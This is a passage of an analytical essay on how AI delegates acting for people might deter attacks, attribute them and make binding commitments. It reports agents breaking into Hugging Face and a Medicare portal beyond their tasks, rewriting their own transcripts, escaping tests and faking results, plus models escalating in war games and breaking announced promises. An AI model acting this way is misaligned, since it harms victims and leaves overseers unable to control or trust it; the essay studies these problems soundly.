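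From 1960, the United States also kept nuclear missiles on submarines that the Soviet Union couldn't reliably find. Jervis explains that this reduced fear on both sides because missiles on submarines are of little use for finding and sinking other submarines. Each side can therefore build as many as it likes without endangering the other's ability to retaliate, whereas each new missile on land is a threat because it can destroy the other side's missiles on land. A superintelligent delegate might endanger that ability to retaliate by finding a way to track submarines.

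Nuclear-armed states have never used nuclear weapons against each other, but countries have attacked nuclear programs that hadn't yet produced a bomb, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. This suggests that a secure means of retaliation deters attack, but that a country is in danger while acquiring one. Among delegates, the most dangerous time might be when some principals have a secure means of retaliation and others are about to get one.

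Luck has also played a part in avoiding nuclear war. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A delegate ordered to retaliate at the first warning might not have waited.

More armed parties also create more chances for such mistakes. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a fatal misunderstanding, the yearly chance of at least one would be about 0.4 percent. With 100 parties, which form 4,950 pairs, it would be 39 percent. If each of 8 billion people had serious dealings with only 50 others, there would be 200 billion pairs and about 20 million fatal misunderstandings a year. Delegates might make far fewer mistakes, but the numbers support Felix's premise that deterrence gets harder as the armed parties multiply.

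### Sabotaging a rival's AI

A frightened state could attack the AI project it fears instead of attacking its rival more broadly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If a state tries to dominate the world with a superintelligence, or risks losing control of one, its rivals will sabotage the project. No state will try, because each expects this response. According to the paper, this standoff already exists between the AI superpowers.

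They expect sabotage to be fairly easy. Agents could corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, and because training runs are unpredictable anyway, the damage might look like bad luck. If covert sabotage failed, a rival could openly attack the data center's power and cooling, then use missiles. Burying a data center to protect it could make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it before it opened.

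To keep sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate. They also recommend building large data centers far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals don't attack a facility that only runs consumer services.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness, because a nuclear power can wait until it is attacked, whereas a saboteur has to recognize a dangerous project before it succeeds. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise related doubts in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A state may act too late if it waits for proof, or attack a harmless project if it acts on suspicion. But mistakenly ruining a training run would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear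 strike, because both countries would survive to negotiate.

Giving billions of delegates the power to sabotage each other's projects would make mistaken attacks much more common. If two rivals each have an independent 1 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for domination, the chance that at least one of them attacks it is about 2 percent. With 100 rivals, it is about 63 percent. This is the unilateralist's curse again, because the most suspicious observer decides for everyone. Such a society might prevent anyone from seizing power, but its delegates would also sabotage a lot of harmless work, such as medical research.

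Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence only between governments that respond rationally to threats, not between individuals. To stop terrorists, they would track AI chips, guard the files that contain advanced models and build in safeguards against misuse. They also argue that a technology shouldn't spread widely if it favors attack and can cause a catastrophe. By that standard, ordinary people shouldn't have delegates that can make pathogens, so this strategy is closer to Felix's restrictions than to Zuckerberg's promise of a superintelligence for everyone.

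### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments have begun to test how AI models behave when they can strike first. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Each day, the models chose among 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began without any conflict. All five models sometimes escalated, and they tended to start arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, so the other models' restraint may have come largely from that training.

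Newer models haven't been more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to give in or withdraw. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides made credible threats, the opposite of what deterrence theory predicts.

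Like the agents in the simulated state of nature, these models may have been continuing familiar stories, and none answered to a principal. Payne's games also began in a crisis. A delegate acting for a real principal would have to consider her survival, and she could tell it to accept a humiliating compromise.

A more useful experiment would give models the game described earlier and change only whether the victim of a surprise attack can retaliate. If the models attacked much less often when the victim could retaliate, that would support deterrence between delegates. If they attacked just as often, giving every principal a secure means of retaliation would mainly get more people killed.

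## Deterrence when attackers can stay anonymous

Secure retaliation can keep the peace between two principals because each would know who had attacked her. If any of a thousand people could have attacked, the victim may be able to retaliate but not know against whom. How well the threat of retaliation deters therefore depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose behalf.

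### What a threat has to outweigh

A threat of punishment deters a calculating attacker if

chance of being identified and punished × penalty > gain from the attack

Suppose stealing a design is worth $100,000 to a principal.

| Chance that someone identifies and punishes her | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $111,000 |
| 10% | $1 million |
| 1% | $10 million |
| 0.01% | $1 billion |

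Harsher penalties can make up for a falling chance of punishment, but only to a point. An attacker can't pay more than she owns, and there is a limit to how bad even prison or death is for her. If the worst available penalty is as bad for her as losing $5 million, a 2 percent chance of it amounts to an expected loss of $100,000, which won't deter an attack that gains her more than that.

For people who accept death, such as Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, no penalty is large enough, even with perfect attribution.

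The political scientist Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* discusses four ways to discourage attacks: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Nye argues that difficulty identifying the attacker doesn't seriously hinder the last three. Denial means making attacks likely to fail, for example by patching software. Entanglement means that the attacker would suffer too, like a thief who ruins the bank that holds her own savings. Norms can restrain people even when nobody is looking. Punishment matters most where defenses are weak and the attacker has little stake in what she destroys.

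### Which machine, which agent, which principal, and whose order

After a delegate attacks, investigators have to find out which machine the attack came from, which agent was using the machine, which principal the agent served, and whether that principal ordered the attack. They can fail at any of these steps. Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American computer systems, came from internet addresses in China. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* explains that the attackers could have been the Chinese government, Chinese civilians, or another country trying to make China look guilty.

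The best-documented case involving AI agents is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents broke into parts of its systems from July 11 to 13, 2026. According to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), they had first worked their way through computers belonging to other parties. Anyone tracing the attack back from Hugging Face would therefore first reach a machine that did not belong to the attacker.

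Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) identified the attacker as an autonomous AI system, but the company could not determine which model it used. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys, and used AI to analyze them in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model. Refusals that would stop a malicious principal can therefore also obstruct the people trying to catch her.

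The next step depended on OpenAI, the responsible party. OpenAI's technical report says that the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in one of OpenAI's security tests. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had come across the name of one of OpenAI's computers in its own investigation, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI without help. But a principal that had attacked deliberately would not have contacted Hugging Face to compare findings.

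OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that nobody ordered the attack and that the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scoring them. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which only OpenAI could have supplied. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning, in which agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment.

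The two companies' accounts are consistent, which is reassuring because a victim has little reason to protect its attacker. The outside check was narrower. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report, and they used AI agents they describe as often unreliable for much of their analysis. The attacking agents had also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale.

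OpenAI itself was slow to understand what its agents were doing. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several missed warnings. On June 27, for example, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of security test and decided not to stop it. A principal could find it even harder to tell what a superintelligent delegate was doing on her behalf.

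METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. As long as such failures are common, a guilty principal can plausibly blame her agent. Obedient delegates would weaken that excuse, but she could still have given a vague order, such as "win the contract, whatever it takes".

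*Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* treats judging an attacker's culpability as a separate obstacle to deterrence, because cyberattacks have indirect effects and often serve several purposes. Finlay and Payne note in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* that a state is responsible for an unlawful act only if the act is legally attributable to it. A court would need a similar rule for when a delegate's act counts as its principal's. Under Hobbes's rule, a representative binds someone only within the authority she gave, so a principal would be excused if her delegate exceeded that authority.

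### A thousand suspects

Suppose any of 1,000 principals could have committed a theft. Investigators have a test that compares the attacker's code with each delegate's known work. It flags the culprit 90 percent of the time and each innocent person 1 percent of the time. On average, it flags 0.9 culprits and about 10 innocent people, so a flagged suspect has about an 8 percent chance of being guilty (0.9/10.89).

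An authority that punished everyone the test flagged would deter thieves quite well, because stealing would raise a principal's chance of punishment from 1 to 90 percent. But it would punish 11 innocent people for every thief. A court that refused to convict on such weak evidence would punish nobody, so it would not deter theft.

Further tests help a great deal if their errors are independent. The table shows what happens when investigators accuse only people whom every test flags.

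| Suspects | Tests | Chance that an accused person is guilty | Chance that the tests catch the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 8% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 89% | 81% |
| 8 billion | 1 | About 1 in 89 million | 90% |
| 8 billion | 6 | 98.5% | 53% |

Each additional test protects innocent people but gives the culprit another chance to escape. If everyone on earth is a suspect, six tests are enough to accuse someone confidently, but nearly half of culprits get away.

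Detectives rarely have to start with everyone, though. If motive and opportunity narrow the 1,000 suspects to 20, a person flagged by one test is 83 percent likely to be guilty. An attacker who makes a demand helps detectives by revealing what she wants. Someone who only wants strangers to die gives them far fewer clues.

Delegates could also make the tests fail together. A delegate that wanted to frame a neighbor might copy the style of her delegate's code, send the attack through her computer and time the attack to fit her habits. The three clues would seem independent but come from the same deception.

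### When better detection makes matters worse

Uncertainty about one attacker also affects everyone else who might attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several possible attackers, at most one of whom can attack at a time. The defender sees some evidence and decides whether to retaliate. She gains from punishing the culprit but loses from punishing anyone else, so she retaliates only when she is confident enough about who attacked.

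A defender can make three kinds of mistake. The first is to miss an attack, as Iran did when its engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence for damage that the Stuxnet worm was doing to their nuclear equipment. The second is to blame the wrong party. In 1998 the US Defense Department initially attributed intrusions into its computers to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The third is to react to an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to enter its voter database, but the intruders were hackers running a test for the party's Michigan branch.

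The model's main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, because the defender suspects him more and them less. In a society of delegates, a few thousand fanatics whom no threat could stop might therefore embolden ordinary criminals, who could expect victims to blame the fanatics.

Attackers can exploit this. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a natural suspect because of its earlier attack on Sony Pictures. In the model, impostors prefer to imitate aggressive parties whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify.

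Better detection can weaken deterrence. In an example adapted from the paper, a defender facing principals A and B retaliates only if she is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first she misses a third of A's attacks, and the rest look like A's work. She also misses a third of B's attacks, while another third look like A's work and the last third clearly look like B's. She then installs a detector that catches every attack by A, but the newly detected ones look like B's work, so she can no longer be sure that an attack that looks like B's came from B.

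| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A's attacks that she misses | One third | None |
| Her confidence in A's guilt when the clues suggest A | 76% | 67% |
| Her confidence in B's guilt when the clues suggest B | 100% | 50% |
| How often A attacks when it can | 80% | 100% |
| How often B attacks when it can | 50% | 100% |

The clues that suggest B attacked are no longer reliable, so the defender stops acting on them, and B attacks more. More of the attacks that look like A's are then really B's, so she stops retaliating against A too. She now notices more attacks than before but punishes none of them.

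Looking for conclusive evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose investigators discover a trait that appears in a quarter of one attacker's attacks and never in a false alarm. An apparent attack without the trait then looks more like a false alarm, so the defender becomes less willing to respond. In the paper's example, the attacker then strikes 33 percent of the time instead of 25 percent.

In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks whose source the defender can correctly identify. As far as deterrence goes, the defender may be better off missing an attack than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party. But a victim may still need to know that her computer is infected, even if she can't tell who infected it.

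Having a milder punishment available can also weaken deterrence, because a defender who is unsure who attacked may use it instead of the harsher one that attackers feared. But in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and his coauthors warn that harsh retaliation after every attack risks hitting the wrong party and could escalate into a catastrophic conflict. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, find that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signaling its ability to retaliate, even if the signals are noisy and the attacker can't verify them.

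The Baliga model has one defender, who suffers a fixed loss when she punishes someone by mistake. Between armed principals, a wrongly accused neighbor could hit back, and each mistake might start another fight. The model also assumes that the defender survives to retaliate.

### Large attacks and small ones

Jon Lindsay argues in *Tipping the Scales* that large attacks are easier to attribute than small ones. An ambitious intrusion usually takes more preparation and more steps, so the attacker has more chances to leave evidence, and a victim who has lost a great deal is willing to pay for a long investigation. On this view, the many petty anonymous crimes online are weak evidence about whether deterrence works against serious attacks.

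The incidents of 2026 fit his argument. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company brought in outside specialists, reported the incident to the police and reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. A smaller breach in Australia went unnoticed for much longer. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorized access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance program, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Government systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

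Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to June 19, Australian time. OpenAI reviewed past activity and had recorded the breach internally by August 12. It emailed the agency on September 10, 83 days after the breach. Without that review, the Australian government might never have found out. But two incidents can't establish a pattern, and neither involved a person who had ordered an attack and was trying to escape punishment.

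Lindsay's argument is least reassuring about contagious germs. Because they spread on their own, someone who kills a million people may leave no more evidence than someone who kills ten. The investigation would be enormous, but it might have only a single release to work from.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the FBI took almost seven years to identify its main suspect, the army scientist Bruce Ivins. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Genetic evidence led investigators to a flask in his laboratory, but more than a hundred people had access to anthrax from it. In 2011, a US National Research Council panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from.

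### Registries, logs and liability

Genetic forensics could improve on this by looking for signs of who designed an organism. In a 2020 competition, the best programs usually ranked the laboratory that designed a piece of DNA among the ten most likely candidates, out of more than a thousand. But those laboratories weren't trying to hide, and a delegate could imitate another designer's habits or avoid having any of its own.

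These methods also need a large reference collection, because investigators can't match a sample to a laboratory they know nothing about. A central registry of designs and samples would make matching easier, but it could give a thief a catalog of dangerous organisms. Laboratories could instead keep their own records and let investigators search them after an attack, provided that every laboratory cooperated.

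For attacks over the internet, an agent identifier could work like a license plate. Each delegate would sign its messages with a secret key, and a registrar would know which principal was behind the key. Banks, laboratories and websites could refuse to deal with unregistered delegates.

This doesn't require one central registry. Many organizations issue the certificates that browsers use to check websites, and competing registrars could likewise issue certificates to delegates, revealing a principal's name only under a court order. The registrars would need a shared way to stop one person from registering under many false names, and government identity records would be the obvious choice.

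An identifier shows whose key an agent used, but the key may be stolen. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials. Identifiers would also do little against an attack that doesn't require anyone's permission, such as releasing a germ in a train station.

Logs can help establish what a principal ordered, but only if neither she nor her delegate can rewrite them unnoticed. The delegate could regularly send a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the log, to several independent keepers. If anyone later changed the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint. The keepers wouldn't have to see the log's contents, and no central registry would be necessary. But a principal could secretly run a second delegate without a log, and ruling that out would require a nearly complete register of the machines able to run one.

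Under strict liability, a principal would pay for any harm her delegate caused, whether or not she intended it, so it would matter less what she had ordered. She would have a reason to supervise her delegate and protect its keys, so the rule could discourage recklessness as well as malice. It would need courts but no registry of its own. However, it would also give attackers more reason to frame people, since the owner of a hijacked delegate would pay for somebody else's crime. An exception for hijacking would be fairer, but guilty principals would then claim that someone had hijacked their delegates.

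METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious AI incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyze their training data. A similar body could investigate attacks by delegates and publish its findings, with no power to punish. Neighbors and trading partners could then decide for themselves whether to shun the culprit.

OpenAI invited its investigators in, but a guilty principal would refuse. If her neighbors treated refusal as proof of guilt, they would also punish people who only wanted privacy. Investigators could search her machines against her will only with the help of someone able to overcome her delegate.

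## Binding commitments without a third party

A principal can't turn investigators away after an attack if she bound herself beforehand to let them in. People have long used commitment devices, which make a promise or threat binding on whoever makes it, and delegates could build new ones out of software. Hobbes thought only a sovereign could make such promises reliable. Felix, in *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, expects superintelligences to be able to give each other "pretty ironclad guarantees". If Felix is right, delegates could do some of the sovereign's work themselves.

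### Hostages, deposits and reputation

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argues that people can gain by giving up options. He imagines a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She would promise to keep quiet, but once she is free she has no reason to keep her word. Schelling suggests that she confess something the kidnapper could use to blackmail her. He makes a similar point about a company's legal "right" to be sued, which allows the company to make promises that other people will believe. Threats work the same way, as when an army burns the bridge behind it to show that it won't retreat.

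The value of a commitment is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so without a commitment both defect. If each first hands over something she values at more than 1, and gets it back only if she cooperates, each does better by cooperating.

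Medieval rulers gave their children as hostages to secure their promises. The economist Oliver Williamson pointed out in 1983 that a hostage should be precious to the giver but of little use to the holder, who might otherwise provoke a quarrel to keep it. For example, a principal could give her neighbor the power to erase the only copy of her family photographs. Two people can hold each other's hostages without a third party, whereas a cash deposit usually needs a neutral party to hold it.

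A good reputation is also a kind of deposit, because a cheat loses future business. All these devices fail when betrayal is worth more than anything the cheat could lose, as when a principal might rule the world by breaking her word.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that two players can cooperate in a single round without hostages or a future to protect. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a computer program that chooses it. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read. Suppose both players submit this one:

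*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The files match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If B submits any other program, the files don't match, so A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

This works because changing B's program also changes A's move, so B can't wait until A has cooperated and then defect. The computer only has to work out the moves. Tennenholtz notes that it need not be the authority that carries them out, but he assumes that the players make the moves their programs output.

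### Cooperating without an exact copy

Cooperation that depends on programs being exact copies is very fragile. Andrew Critch explains in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one program, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make the other defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues warn in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that a population of such programs would resemble a war between incompatible cliques. Delegates from different companies would defect against each other, and so would two delegates from the same company if only one had installed an update.

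Barasz and colleagues replace copying with proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's move depends on the other's, so it might seem that both could just as easily defect. But a result in mathematical logic, Löb's theorem, rules that out:

1. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each FairBot will find it and cooperate.
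2. Anyone can confirm this from the code, so it is itself provable that a proof of mutual cooperation would make mutual cooperation true.
3. According to Löb's theorem, whenever it is provable that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, the statement is itself provable.
4. A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. As long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, nobody can exploit a FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it. Real computers can't search for proofs forever, so Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited computing power.

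FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, which Barasz and colleagues consider wasteful. Their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against programs that always cooperate. If a principal had their delegate cooperate unconditionally as a gesture of goodwill, FairBots would cooperate with it, but PrudentBots would exploit it.

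However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper et al., 2025) explains that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do, so proof may be impractical for delegates. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids proofs by having each program simulate the other. Two programs that only did this would never finish, because each simulation would contain another. Oesterheld's program therefore has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, it does whatever the other program does in the simulation.

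If that probability is 1 percent, the chain of simulations between two of these programs runs about 100 levels deep on average before one of them cooperates unconditionally. Each level above copies the move from the level below, so both programs always cooperate. An opponent that always defects averages 1.02 against the program instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

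Running a hundred nested simulations of a superintelligence would take a lot of computing power. The simulated delegate must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, or it could cooperate there and defect in reality. But delegates may not need to know so much about each other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, a 2023 paper by Oesterheld and others, shows that players can sometimes cooperate even if they see only a number measuring how different their programs are. This would help a principal whose delegate's code contains her secrets, such as the lowest price she would accept for her house.

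### Which agreements programs can support

Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain much more than fair cooperation. His result is a folk theorem, which is game theorists' name for a proof that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. A player's threat point is the most she can guarantee herself if everyone else tries to hurt her. Programs can support any outcome the players could produce by choosing moves, whether or not they randomize, as long as everyone gets at least her threat point. If all the programs match, each plays its part in the agreed outcome. If exactly one player submits a different program, all the others punish her.

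In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player's threat point is 1. Suppose the agreed program makes A cooperate every time but lets B defect 40 percent of the time. A then gets an average of 1.2 and B gets 2.4. A can't improve on this alone, because she would get at most 1 with any other program.

Much harsher agreements are possible if the players have weapons. When others can ruin a principal, her threat point is close to nothing, so an agreement that takes nearly everything she owns can be stable. If she resisted, her fellow victims would help punish her, because their programs also punish anyone who deviates. The victims could escape by changing their programs together, since the theorem covers only deviations by a single player, but they would have to coordinate without alerting the people who benefit.

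Program equilibrium therefore shows that delegates could keep agreements without a sovereign, but not that the agreements would be worth keeping. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium. Cooper et al. find that programs that rely only on simulating each other can sustain a wide range of outcomes, but they need a shared source of random numbers to sustain every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

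### Language models with visible strategies

Reading an opponent's program used to be too hard to be useful. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three did not use it and played randomly.

Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 percent of the time when meaningless strings replaced nearly every name in the code.

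Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs for repeated games after reading the program their opponent had used in the previous round. They told some agents to cooperate honestly, some to deceive and some to maximize their score. In a simulation where successful types multiplied, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the score-maximizers always won. So visible code can protect honest agents, but not reliably, even with two players and complete transparency.

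Glass uses strategies written in plain English. One player at a time reads the other's strategy and decides whether to split a sum of money or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 applied nine such strategies to each other, and two other models each agreed with at least 96 percent of its decisions. The strategy that splits with anyone who would split with it came first, the one that always splits came eighth, and the one that always keeps everything came last.

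Glass also simulated how a population of these strategies would evolve under strong selection, and found that conditional cooperation can produce societies with opposite ideas about whom to punish. From 79.6 percent of the starting mixes, the population settled into a state where some members punished those who shared with everyone, because unconditional sharing helps takers survive. The unconditional sharers then nearly disappeared. From the other 20.4 percent, the population came to include members who protected unconditional sharers by punishing anyone who would exploit them.

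Cooperation requires unusually little sacrifice in this game, since receiving one share makes up for giving about five. The model that applied the strategies also always carried them out, so nobody could publish one strategy and follow another.

Without that guarantee, language models often break their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine leading models announced a move publicly and then chose one privately. They departed from their announcements in about 56.6 percent of scenarios, and most models did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. *When Agents Lie* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) recorded three models' private plans over ten rounds. In the games with the most deception, the models had already planned to break more than 90 percent of the announcements they broke. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated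 them as cheap talk, and the earnings gap between them lasted all ten rounds.

A model may also promise something it is unable to do, a failure that *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines. A delegate would need to check both that another delegate's promise is sincere and that the other delegate is able to keep it.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. Six models, each told to maximize its own points, played four games. The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, first in an even mix and then after a simulation in which successful models became more common.

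| Arrangement | Even mix | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record visible | 32% | Not measured |
| The same, with records of the partner's past partners too | 23% | Not measured |
| Playing repeatedly with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts that transfer points | 80% | Nearly 100% |

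Contracts and mediators worked best in the even mix, but the experimenters' software had to carry them out. Repeated play with the same partner worked nearly as well in the end without any enforcement, which is encouraging for delegates who deal with each other often and can survive a betrayal. Reputation, which strangers in a large society would have to rely on, worked badly. This may be partly due to the models, which cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

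### Whether the code shown is the code running

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* predicts that cooperation would easily collapse if players could fake their code or if one had more computing power to analyze the other. Other people can rely on a delegate's published code only if they know that the delegate is actually running it, that the principal can't override the delegate, and that she has no second agent that isn't bound.

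Hardware attestation could help with the first problem. A special chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. A neighbor's delegate checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code.

The neighbor then has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the key. In 2025, researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech demonstrated an attack, WireTap, that lets someone with physical access to an Intel server extract such a key using equipment that cost less than $1,000. This is a serious weakness for delegates, because the person with physical access is usually the owner, whose promise the chip is supposed to guarantee.

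Principals could put the machines in a building that both sides guard. They could also run the same program on chips from three manufacturers and accept a decision only if all three chips produce it. If each manufacturer independently had a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, there would be a 0.1 percent chance that all three were. But manufacturers often share suppliers and designs, so one flaw could affect all of them. And a company that could forge signatures for every delegate's chip would be well placed to become the sovereign.

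The second problem, hidden agents, is harder. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify agreements about AI, in which chips in large data centers would occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would check the records from a sample of chips against the owner's account of what she did. If 1 percent of the chips in a data center had been doing secret work, and their records showed it, checking 300 at random would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. This works only for chips that inspectors know about, so Shavit also wants to track who owns the chips. That wouldn't help if delegates ran well on laptops.

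Preventing the third problem, overriding, conflicts with obedience. If a principal can cancel her delegate's promises, nobody has much reason to rely on them, so she has to give up some control when she signs. She might regret this if, for example, her delegate was bound never to work on a certain germ and so couldn't help with a vaccine when the germ appeared. An expiry date would limit such mistakes, but others would lose the promise's protection when it passed. In the wars Fearon describes, where one side fears the other's growing strength, a promise that expires too soon wouldn't remove the reason to attack now.

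### Deposits held by software

Smart contracts are programs on a shared ledger, such as Ethereum, that can hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. Two principals could each lock up a deposit, and whoever breaks their agreement would forfeit hers to the other. Thousands of computers keep copies of the ledger and check each other's work, so the principals don't need a bank or a court to hold the money.

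Smart contracts depend on the people who run the computers that execute them. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in a smart contract and took ether then worth roughly $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO. Most of Ethereum's users switched to a new version of the ledger that reversed the theft, while a minority kept the old one. The reversal showed that a large enough majority can undo a supposedly unbreakable contract, which makes that majority a third party, although no single person controls it.

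A smart contract also has no direct access to events outside the ledger. If the deposit depends on whether a principal made a pathogen, somebody has to investigate and report the answer. The parties could name several independent AI judges in advance and release the deposit according to the majority's ruling. This could settle many commercial disputes, because the money is already locked up and the loser doesn't have to cooperate.

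### Races to commit

The same devices can make threats binding. If two principals dispute $1 million, either could bind her delegate to start a ruinous fight unless she gets $900,000.

| | B stays flexible | B binds herself |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | $500,000 each | A gets $100,000, B gets $900,000 |
| **A binds herself** | A gets $900,000, B gets $100,000 | Each loses $1 million |

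A delegate that knows its rival is already bound does best to give in, so each wants to commit first. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this problem a commitment race in 2019. Delegates could bind themselves within milliseconds of noticing a dispute, or long before one arose. The earlier a delegate commits, the less it knows about whether its rival has done the same.

Suppose neither can see whether the other has bound herself. If each binds herself with a probability of about 27 percent, neither can do better by changing her own odds. About 7 percent of the time both are bound, and then they fight. Each gets about $393,000 on average, less than if commitment had been impossible and they had split the money.

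A delegate could discourage threats by binding itself never to give in to anyone who commits to a threat first. Someone who knew this would expect to lose $1 million by threatening the delegate, rather than gain $900,000. But the two sides may disagree about what counts as a threat. A principal who thinks she deserves $600,000 may regard her demand as fair while her rival's delegate treats it as extortion, and both delegates are then committed to fighting.

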